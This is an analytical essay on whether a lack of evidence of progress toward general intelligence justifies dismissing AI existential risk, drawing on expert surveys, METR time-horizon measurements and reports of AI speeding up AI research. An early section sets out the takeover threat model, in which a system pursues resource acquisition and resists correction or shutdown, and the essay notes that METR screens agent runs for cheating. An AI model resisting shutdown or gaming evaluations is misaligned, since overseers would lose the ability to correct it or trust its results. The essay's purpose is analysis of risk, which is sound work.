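# Does a lack of evidence for progress toward general intelligence justify dismissing existential risk from AI?

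## The argument for dismissing the risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Samuel Butler wrote about machines taking over in 1863. I. J. Good gave the fear its modern form in 1965 with the idea of a machine that designs machines better than itself, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In May 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that expert estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe range from 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, according to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep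 learning.

One argument for putting the risk near zero is that AI research shows no real progress toward general intelligence, so a catastrophe is unlikely in the foreseeable future, and governments and researchers can set the risk aside. The usual reply is that even a small chance of an enormous loss may deserve effort. Much of the dispute depends on how the terms are defined.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions are "all over the map". Some writers mean human-level intelligence, some a system that beats people in every area, some a system that is good at economically useful thinking, and some a new form of superintelligent life. The argument for dismissing the risk depends on a demanding definition, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks,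 because the claim that evidence of progress is lacking is much harder to defend under looser ones. Narrow AI, by contrast, works in only one or a few domains. Seth Baum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* gives the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi. It was more general than most systems of its day but could do nothing outside structured board games. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. Bostrom defines it as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

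In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use "existential risk" to mean extinction, since most of the AI debate is about extinction. They also cite a wider definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. The wider definition is better for judging whether to dismiss the risk, because an estimate that covers only extinction leaves out part of the harm.

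Likelihood means the probability that an event happens within a stated number of years. The number matters because a catastrophe could be very improbable over five years and fairly probable over eighty. Much of this debate depends on the phrase "the foreseeable future", which doesn't specify a number of years. Impact is the size of the harm if the event happens, and it can't be inferred from a low likelihood.

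Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual reasoning for expecting a catastrophe from a machine that thinks as well as a person. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever final goal a system has, certain intermediate goals help with almost all of them, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system that can improve its own design might also pass human ability quickly, because each improvement would make the next one easier. When people noticed that the system was not doing what they had meant and tried to correct it or shut it down, it would resist, and it would be better than they are at planning and persuasion. Critics dispute every step of this argument, and the last step assumes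 superintelligence, which is more than AGI. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a separate danger, that people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which does not require AGI.

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the argument for dismissal runs as follows.

1. AI research shows no evidence of progress toward AGI.
2. So AGI is unlikely in the foreseeable future.
3. So a catastrophe caused by AGI is unlikely in the foreseeable future.
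4. So the risk may be dismissed.

The inference from unlikely AGI to unlikely catastrophe is the soundest part. AGI cannot cause a catastrophe before it exists. Let A stand for the arrival of AGI within some period and C for a catastrophe that AGI causes within the same period. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A),

where P(C | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if AGI does arrive. That second factor is at most 1, so P(C) can never exceed P(A). Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance over the next twenty years must give the catastrophe 5% or less over those years, and a good deal less if AGI would probably turn out harmless. (Weapons that people build with narrower systems fall outside this bound.)

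The rest of the argument depends on further premises. Missing evidence supports a low likelihood only if progress would show well before AGI arrived and observers would recognise it. Moving from a low likelihood to dismissal also requires a premise about how bad the event would be and how great a burden the precautions would impose, because a claim about what will happen doesn't by itself establish what people should do.

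People still make this argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) sorts risks by the evidence for them. It classes job losses and the concentration of power as observable, and misaligned superintelligence as speculative. It also objects that the idea of an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Good described, has gone sixty years without empirical validation.

### Calo's version

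Ryan Calo, a lawyer and professor at the University of Washington, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). The law review essay is mostly about justice, the use of force, safety, privacy and jobs, and discusses the end of humanity only in its last few pages. Calo, who says he has no formal training in AI, relies on critics inside the field who see no path to a machine that rivals human intelligence across all domains. A program can beat anyone at chess, but he writes that nothing in the literature on machine learning, search or reinforcement learning "points the way toward modeling even the intelligence of a lower mammal in full".

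Calo also makes arguments that do not depend on the state of research. Even a superintelligence, he argues, would have no reason to want to rule the world unless somebody programmed it to want that; as LeCun puts it, computers do not have testosterone. Calo then considers three ways AI might end humanity. He treats a machine that kills people out of malice, or to make room for itself, as Hollywood fiction. He thinks a machine is unlikely to destroy the world while pursuing an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, because it would have to be too primitive to look past a single goal yet clever enough to outwit everybody. He worries more about a person or group using AI to attack society, though he sees few ways this could lead to extinction. The first two points, if they hold, lower P(C | A), so a reader who finds the claim about missing progress less plausible now than in 2017 still has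 to answer them.

Two details weaken Calo's claim about progress, even on its own terms. His main text denies that there is a path to machines that rival people in all domains, but a footnote defines AGI more loosely, as systems that work in more than one domain without necessarily mastering every cognitive task. There could be plenty of evidence of progress toward the looser kind even if there is none for the more demanding kind. He also attributes to the "mainstream AI community" the view that machines able to form an intent to harm are hundreds of years away, although surveys had already pointed to something nearer. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person within this century, though they thought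 the date very hard to predict. Doing a job is a different milestone from intending harm, but "this century" is still much sooner than "hundreds of years".

Calo does not go as far as the strong conclusion, however. He grants that any risk to humanity would merit some thought and debate, and that how much attention to give "a remote but dire threat" is a difficult policy question. He considers opportunity cost the strongest argument against dwelling on the subject, because time and money spent on an imagined apocalypse are not spent on the harms AI causes now. This argument is separate from the one about missing progress, since it could hold if AGI were fairly near and could fail if AGI were far away but attention to it took almost no time or money.

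### Etzioni's survey and the 25-year horizon

A year before Calo's essay, Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support the claim that the danger is distant with survey data. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent one question on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) said never.

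Etzioni took this to mean that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered him in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They point out that the survey had no question about a threat. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that anyone who gave a later date was unconcerned. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was concerned. Bostrom's own survey did include a question about danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell add that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for repeating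 an insult to Bostrom and remarked that time would tell, but he did not address the climate comparison.

Climate science rests on measurements of a process already under way, and in 2016 forecasts of superintelligence had no evidence of comparable strength. But Dafoe and Russell need the comparison only to show that a date more than 25 years away is not by itself a reason for unconcern. The survey also has a weakness that they do not mention. Its published figures group a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 with one who expected it in the year 4000, and they do not show how likely either thought an earlier date was. Someone deciding about precautions would want to know about even a small chance of early arrival.

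### Four things that "dismiss" can mean

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish denial, which holds that there is no danger, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. This distinction is useful but too coarse here, because someone who wants to dismiss the risk may be recommending any of four policies: denying that the catastrophe can happen, spending nothing on the risk, ranking it below present harms, or postponing work on it. If Calo's evidence is sound, and nobody in 2017 could see a path to AGI, it supports some of these policies much more strongly than others.

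A lack of evidence for progress toward general intelligence gives almost no support to the claim that AI cannot outsmart humanity. Baum names Selmer Bringsjord and Drew McDermott as scholars who make this claim. It needs an argument from principle, which a lack of results so far does not provide. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* treats it as surprising that AI researchers themselves now call such AI impossible. Dafoe and Russell cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the prospect of energy from atoms "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One anecdote is little evidence about AI, but it does show that an eminent expert can overlook a workable approach.

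Spending nothing is a more modest position, since one can grant that an event is possible and still think it deserves no effort. A low probability supports this position, but it may not be low enough. In the 1990s the US Congress had NASA track large asteroids, although Baum puts the odds of a collision at about one in 5,000 per century. Anyone who approves of that programme and thinks an AGI catastrophe is more likely than an asteroid collision needs some further reason for spending nothing, perhaps that there is no useful work to fund. Baum suggests that the odds for AGI could be as high as one in a hundred or even one in ten over a century, but this is a rough judgement from the pace of research and the worry among experts, and he offers no calculation for it.

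The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* also bears on the case for spending nothing. It leaves open whether AI is on course toward general intelligence. It holds that even philosophers with compelling reasons to reject the arguments for existential risk "should acknowledge that they might be wrong", so discussion can be justified and fruitful even for someone who thinks the probability very low. This is a modest claim, because discussion takes few resources. It rules out refusing to discuss the risk but doesn't settle how much, if anything, to spend on research.

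Many moderate critics want to rank existential risk below present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction through a rogue superintelligence unlikely but "not an impossibility", and puts present challenges first. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues for addressing more urgent harms first. A low likelihood of extinction supports this ranking, but justifying it also requires knowing how bad present harms are and whether work on one problem takes anything away from the other. We can't learn either from the state of AGI research.

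A lack of progress is evidence about timing, so of the arguments for dismissing the risk, it best supports the one for postponing concern. Baum places Etzioni among those who accept that AI might one day match people, but who think that day is so remote that worrying about it now is premature. Postponing concern also assumes that protective measures will take less time to develop than remains. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who are openly hostile to the sceptics, object that safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than the machines. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom they quote, gives another reason for waiting. He compares designing specific safeguards now to trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of a car. If he is right, early work of that kind is wasted however probable the catastrophe is. His objection concerns what safety research can achieve without a machine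 to study, so a low probability of AGI neither proves nor refutes it.

### The questions in order

Someone who wants to judge the argument for dismissal has to answer these questions, more or less in this order:

1. Is evidence of progress toward AGI really missing, and in which sense of "AGI"?
2. If it is missing, what probability follows, and over how many years?
3. How likely is it that the reasoning behind that probability is itself mistaken?
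4. What is the expected loss, that is, the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its impact and added up?
5. Is there a probability so small that decision-makers may treat it as zero, and does this one fall below it?
6. What should they do if nobody can defend any particular probability?
7. Should they act now, wait, or put present harms first?
8. How did similar judgements about other speculative technologies turn out?

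## Check whether evidence of progress is missing

The claim that AI shows no progress toward general intelligence has three versions, and each needs different evidence. The first is that new systems are no nearer to AGI than old ones were. The second is that AI keeps getting better at particular jobs without becoming more general, which was roughly Calo's view in 2017. The third is that AI is becoming more general, but present methods will stop yielding gains before they reach AGI.

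The no-progress version would look strong if each generation of models failed at the same work as the last. It is wrong if later models reliably finish long and varied tasks that earlier ones could not. If the tasks-only version is right, gains will stay in fields where developers can train a model against an automatic check, mostly coding and mathematics, and scores on other work will hardly move. Gains where no such check exists would count against it. The stall version is harder to test because it is a forecast. Slowing gains despite rising spending would support it, and so would an ability that stayed near zero through several generations of models. Continued growth makes a stall less plausible but can't rule it out, since growth can stop without slowing first.

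### The sceptical evidence of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had polled its Fellows for Etzioni in 2016. For a March 2025 report, it asked its wider community a related question, whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. About 475 people answered the survey. According to AAAI (2025), about 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research lab. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53% were in North America, and that the survey accompanied a study of 17 research topics by 24 experienced researchers.

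That result is relevant to the stall version but hardly to the other two. A researcher who thought models were quickly becoming more general but still lacked one important idea would have answered "unlikely", and so would one who saw no progress at all. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. By early 2025 developers were already using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Some respondents might have counted more of that as scaling and others as something new. The survey also collected opinions, mostly from academics, before any of the 2026 models existed. Corporate researchers, who see unreleased systems but also have a financial stake in them, made up less than a fifth of respondents.

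The Brookings commentary of July 2025 relied on this survey and made no measurements of its own. As evidence of a slowdown, it said that OpenAI had planned a model as GPT-5, run into performance problems and released it as GPT-4.5, a modest improvement that still made up answers about 37% of the time. The earlier GPT-4o did so nearly 60% of the time, so this was some improvement, though OpenAI's newest reasoning models did worse than their predecessors. The commentary also cited an Apple paper in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. It concluded that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

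*Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, focuses on recursive self-improvement, the runaway process that Good described. It finds that no design has ever shown this in a sustained, open-ended and autonomous form. In experiments, systems improved slightly for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and human researchers conceived every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025. The paper supports this with two charts, both of which have problems.

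One chart shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. The line is labeled "observed", but the paper calculated it by putting the growth of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) into a published scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute rises. This method gives a smooth line whatever the models actually do, so the chart can't show that nothing accelerated. The other chart compares yearly research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100% on MMLU, so the gains have to shrink as models approach the top, even if their ability is still growing. The finding about self-improvement doesn't depend on either chart, and later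 evidence tests it more directly.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a different kind of evidence four months before the Brookings commentary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Tests of this kind avoid MMLU's score ceiling as long as METR can find longer tasks.

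METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and a program that lets it act step by step, then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by cheating. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

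P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where METR picks a and b to match that model's results. The chance of success is one half when a = b ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). A stricter 80% horizon requires four successes for every failure. It works out as e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is always shorter.

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes, o3 121 minutes and GPT-5 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three years after GPT-4, reached 320 minutes, about ninety times GPT-4's horizon. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 196 days on average, or grown about 3.6-fold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, or grown about 17-fold a year.

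Given these numbers, the no-progress version is wrong unless the tasks have nothing to do with general intelligence. The longer tasks require several abilities. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault, which someone can understand only if they remember what they have already tried. AAAI's own list of what current models lack includes planning, memory and reasoning over long stretches.

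The rate of growth is much less certain than its direction. When METR switched from its old tasks to the new ones, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, a still stronger model, to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Those tasks can show that a model is very capable, but they include too few hard problems to measure how capable it is.

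METR addressed this on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from its tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

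A horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew it would need less time. METR also writes that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model's success also varies among tasks shorter than its horizon. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

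### The Epoch index and the problem of scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, so one saturated test matters less. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise is 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

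Index points mean little by themselves. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to the rate METR measured. This is weak confirmation, since the rule itself comes from comparing the index with METR's results, and Naam quotes it to attack how people use it.

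A more basic difficulty, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that AI has no scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, the way every degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, need such a scale. Every available measure tracks something related to capability, and may exaggerate or understate the actual improvement.

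If Lewis is right, sceptics can't use falling MMLU gains to prove a slowdown, and enthusiasts can't use rising time horizons to prove an acceleration. But we can still rank models without knowing how far apart they are, so a dispute about the shape of the curve doesn't change the ranking. The no-progress version of the argument requires newer models to be no better than older ones, and they are clearly better on METR's tasks and Epoch AI's combined benchmarks.

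### AI systems doing AI research

Later evidence weakens what Brookings wrote about AI agents and research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents, which write and run programs on their own. It sorts the tasks by how long a person would need and estimates how often the agents finish without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which is fairly close to a technician's job, but 35% of the time at launching them and only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

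These numbers come from OpenAI, which sells the agents and itself points out a flaw in the data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that part of the rise may reflect what researchers choose to delegate. If they learn which tasks an agent can do and stop giving it the others, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. Growing trust can also lead them to delegate harder work, which would lower the rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to fix, and that more research activity doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

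Naam uses the same kind of data to challenge the benchmarks. He calculates that AI can handle real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 times higher than his Google figure and 33 times higher than his OpenAI figure. Testers' lack of context, which METR warns about, would explain a gap of only perhaps ten times. Naam also finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

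Naam's comparison is a strong reason to doubt that an AI credited with "a week of human work" on a benchmark can do a week of anybody's job. It gives less support to the no-progress version, because Naam calls the real-world abilities impressive and disputes their size and speed. His numbers also depend heavily on the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of tasks ten times longer than 16 minutes, and an assistant that fails half the time can still be worth having if its failures are easy to spot and the work runs cheaply in parallel.

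Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether any of this speeds up the development of AI at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to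 the use of AI.

Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower. About six weeks earlier, according to Zvi, the company's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 for the later Haiku 5.5, and explains that METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A sceptic can still reasonably say that nobody has established a lasting doubling of the pace, since 1.5 and 1.9 both fall within METR's wide range.

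Other reasons for caution are stronger than the gap between those figures. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR concedes that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used as a baseline, which would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster, so outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic's staff supplied some of the most dramatic numbers, including informal polls in which people claimed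 to work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these as very weak evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with much of the report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it's hard to say exactly how much. He added that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's models as of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

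Taken literally, the central finding of *Humanity in the Age of AI* still holds. METR's interviewees described AI as an assistant, and no source reports a system that repeatedly redesigns itself without people. But the paper treated the lack of autonomous self-improvement as a sign that AI contributes nothing to its own progress. That no longer follows, because AI can speed up each round of development while people remain involved. Infobae's account of the OpenAI report suggests that even the paper's point about human ideas is weakening. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of those working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers working on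 later training and on safety monitoring still credited all of their central ideas to people.

### Checkable work and judgement

The tasks-only version is stronger. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right, and it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where success is vague and may take years to show. Most of the measurements so far cover tasks with answers that a computer can check quickly.

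In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued for more realistic tests, said the result did not surprise him. Earlier work by METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and that their results drop substantially when a person judges the whole piece of work instead of a program checking the output. OpenAI researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in August, when agents were spreading through nearly every stage of research, they still rarely did high-level planning.

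However, METR has also measured time horizons outside software and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, which suggests that progress isn't limited to coding. Current models are also more general than older specialists such as AlphaZero, which would never have become able to draft a report by getting better at chess. A current model can write code, answer technical questions, analyse data and, though badly, grade philosophical arguments. Between August and October, agents at OpenAI did worse at engineering than at some other work, succeeding at 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, compared with 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones.

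It is still unclear whether skill at checkable work carries over into judgement, even slowly. METR's new tasks can't settle this yet, because a single round of testing measures the level of ability but not the trend. A result of zero useful evaluation designs in November 2026 would be consistent with models never acquiring this ability or with their acquiring it in the next generation. Their horizon on software tasks was also close to zero a few years ago. If two or three further generations still produce no useful designs while their coding horizons stretch to months, the tasks-only version will be much more credible than it is now. At present it holds as a description of a lag, but not as a denial that AI has become any more general, because one model can do such a wide range of work.

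### Whether present methods will stall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, thinks AI will have to return to symbolic reasoning, in which a program works with explicit rules and symbols. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2023 that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained, because most knowledge of the world isn't in words. The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are more hopeful. They expect significant progress toward general agents, but only from data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment.

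These arguments apply less neatly to the systems of 2026 than to those of 2023. A model that practises programming by running code and checking whether it works no longer learns from language alone, and it already generates some of the experience that Silver and Sutton ask for. It also relies on ordinary software, which is symbolic, for part of its work. LeCun could fairly answer that a programming sandbox is a very small part of the world, and Marcus could answer that adding tools to a language model doesn't give it sound reasoning. But if developers can keep extending present methods like this, it becomes unclear which methods the forecast "present methods will stall" covers, and people may never agree on whether it came true.

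The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects that general intelligence presupposes sentience, and that language models have no mechanism for feeling anything. She may well be right about a richer idea of intelligence. But the argument for dismissing existential risk concerns machines that match people at cognitive tasks, and a machine could do that, and use that ability to do harm, without feeling pain. Her objection would support the claim that progress has stalled only with a further argument that some cognitive tasks are impossible without feelings.

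A more practical reason to expect a stall is that the inputs can't grow forever. Brookings was right that exponential growth in a finite system has to end. If Imas and Garicano are right that much of the recent gain came from spending, progress should slow when spending does. OpenAI itself says that a shortage of compute could slow progress, as could tasks that are hard to automate, which would take up a growing share of researchers' time once agents do the rest. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no sign of any that would slow progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

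Brookings thought in July 2025 that the slowdown had already begun. The horizons measured since then and the steady rise of the Epoch index are strong evidence against that. The claim that progress is stalling now rests on a forecast shared by most of AAAI's respondents, that something important is missing and more of the same won't supply it. Nobody has refuted this forecast, and the weak results on judgement give it some support.

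Of the three versions, only the stall remains a serious position, and it is much too weak to support dismissal by itself. If there were no progress, it would be fairly easy to conclude that AGI is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Someone who thinks progress is rapid but may stop short still has to say how likely it is to stop, how soon, and how long researchers would then take to find whatever is missing.

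## Turn the evidence into a probability

The argument for dismissal goes directly from missing evidence to a low probability. Suppose for now that a careful observer looks for clear signs that AGI is near and finds none. How far this should lower the probability that AGI is near depends on how likely such signs would be if it were. For example, a silent smoke detector is good evidence that there is no fire only if the detector has a working battery.

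### When missing evidence counts

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let N stand for the arrival of AGI within ten years, and E for seeing no clear signs of it. Then

P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / [P(E | N) × P(N) + P(E | not N) × P(not N)].

P(N) is the prior, the probability that AGI is near before anyone considers the evidence. Suppose someone starts with a prior of 20%. She thinks there is a 40% chance of seeing no clear signs if AGI is near, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 worlds that fit her beliefs, AGI is near in 200, and 80 of those show no clear signs. It isn't near in the other 800, and 720 of those show no clear signs. In total, 80 + 720 = 800 worlds show no clear signs, and AGI is near in 80 of them. So if she sees no clear signs, her probability falls from 20% to 10%.

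If AGI would approach without clear signs only 10% of the time, 20 of the 200 worlds show no clear signs instead of 80, and her probability falls to 20 out of 740, or 2.7%. Her prior and her observation are the same as before, so the whole difference comes from her opinion about how visible the approach of AGI would be. She can't settle that by looking at the state of AI research.

To lower her probability from 20% to 0.1%, she would have to put the chance of a silent approach below 0.4%. If she thought silence was equally likely either way, her probability would stay at 20%.

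The same rule requires sceptics to raise their estimate if clear signs appear. If a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and that clear signs have a 90% chance of appearing if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, seeing them should raise her estimate to 69%. METR's rising time horizons are at least candidates for such signs. She can reply that they aren't the right kind, but then she has to name the right kind in advance. If she rejects each candidate as it turns up, she will conclude that there are "no clear signs" whatever happens, so she can't learn anything from it.

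### Whether signs would show

Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is a test case. His reasoning in September 1933 was sound but incomplete. The year before, two physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei with protons. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but almost every proton missed, so the process used more energy than it released. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and realized that a reaction could keep itself going if a neutron broke a nucleus that then released two more neutrons. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any element that would behave this way. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in uranium at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reaction in December 1942.

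In 1933, atomic energy was nine years away. The route to a chain reaction depended on an idea that nobody had yet had and then on a surprising discovery. There was little visible progress until both had happened, and then it was fast. The story shows what kind of technology arrives with little warning, but it can't show how often experts miss what is coming, because nobody keeps a record of the times they were right to dismiss something.

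This creates a problem for sceptics who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, AGI could be ten years away and show few clear signs today, so P(E | N) is high and the lack of signs is only weak evidence against AGI arriving that soon. The lack of signs would be strong evidence if AGI came from steadily enlarging present systems, because each stage would be visible, but those systems are visibly improving.

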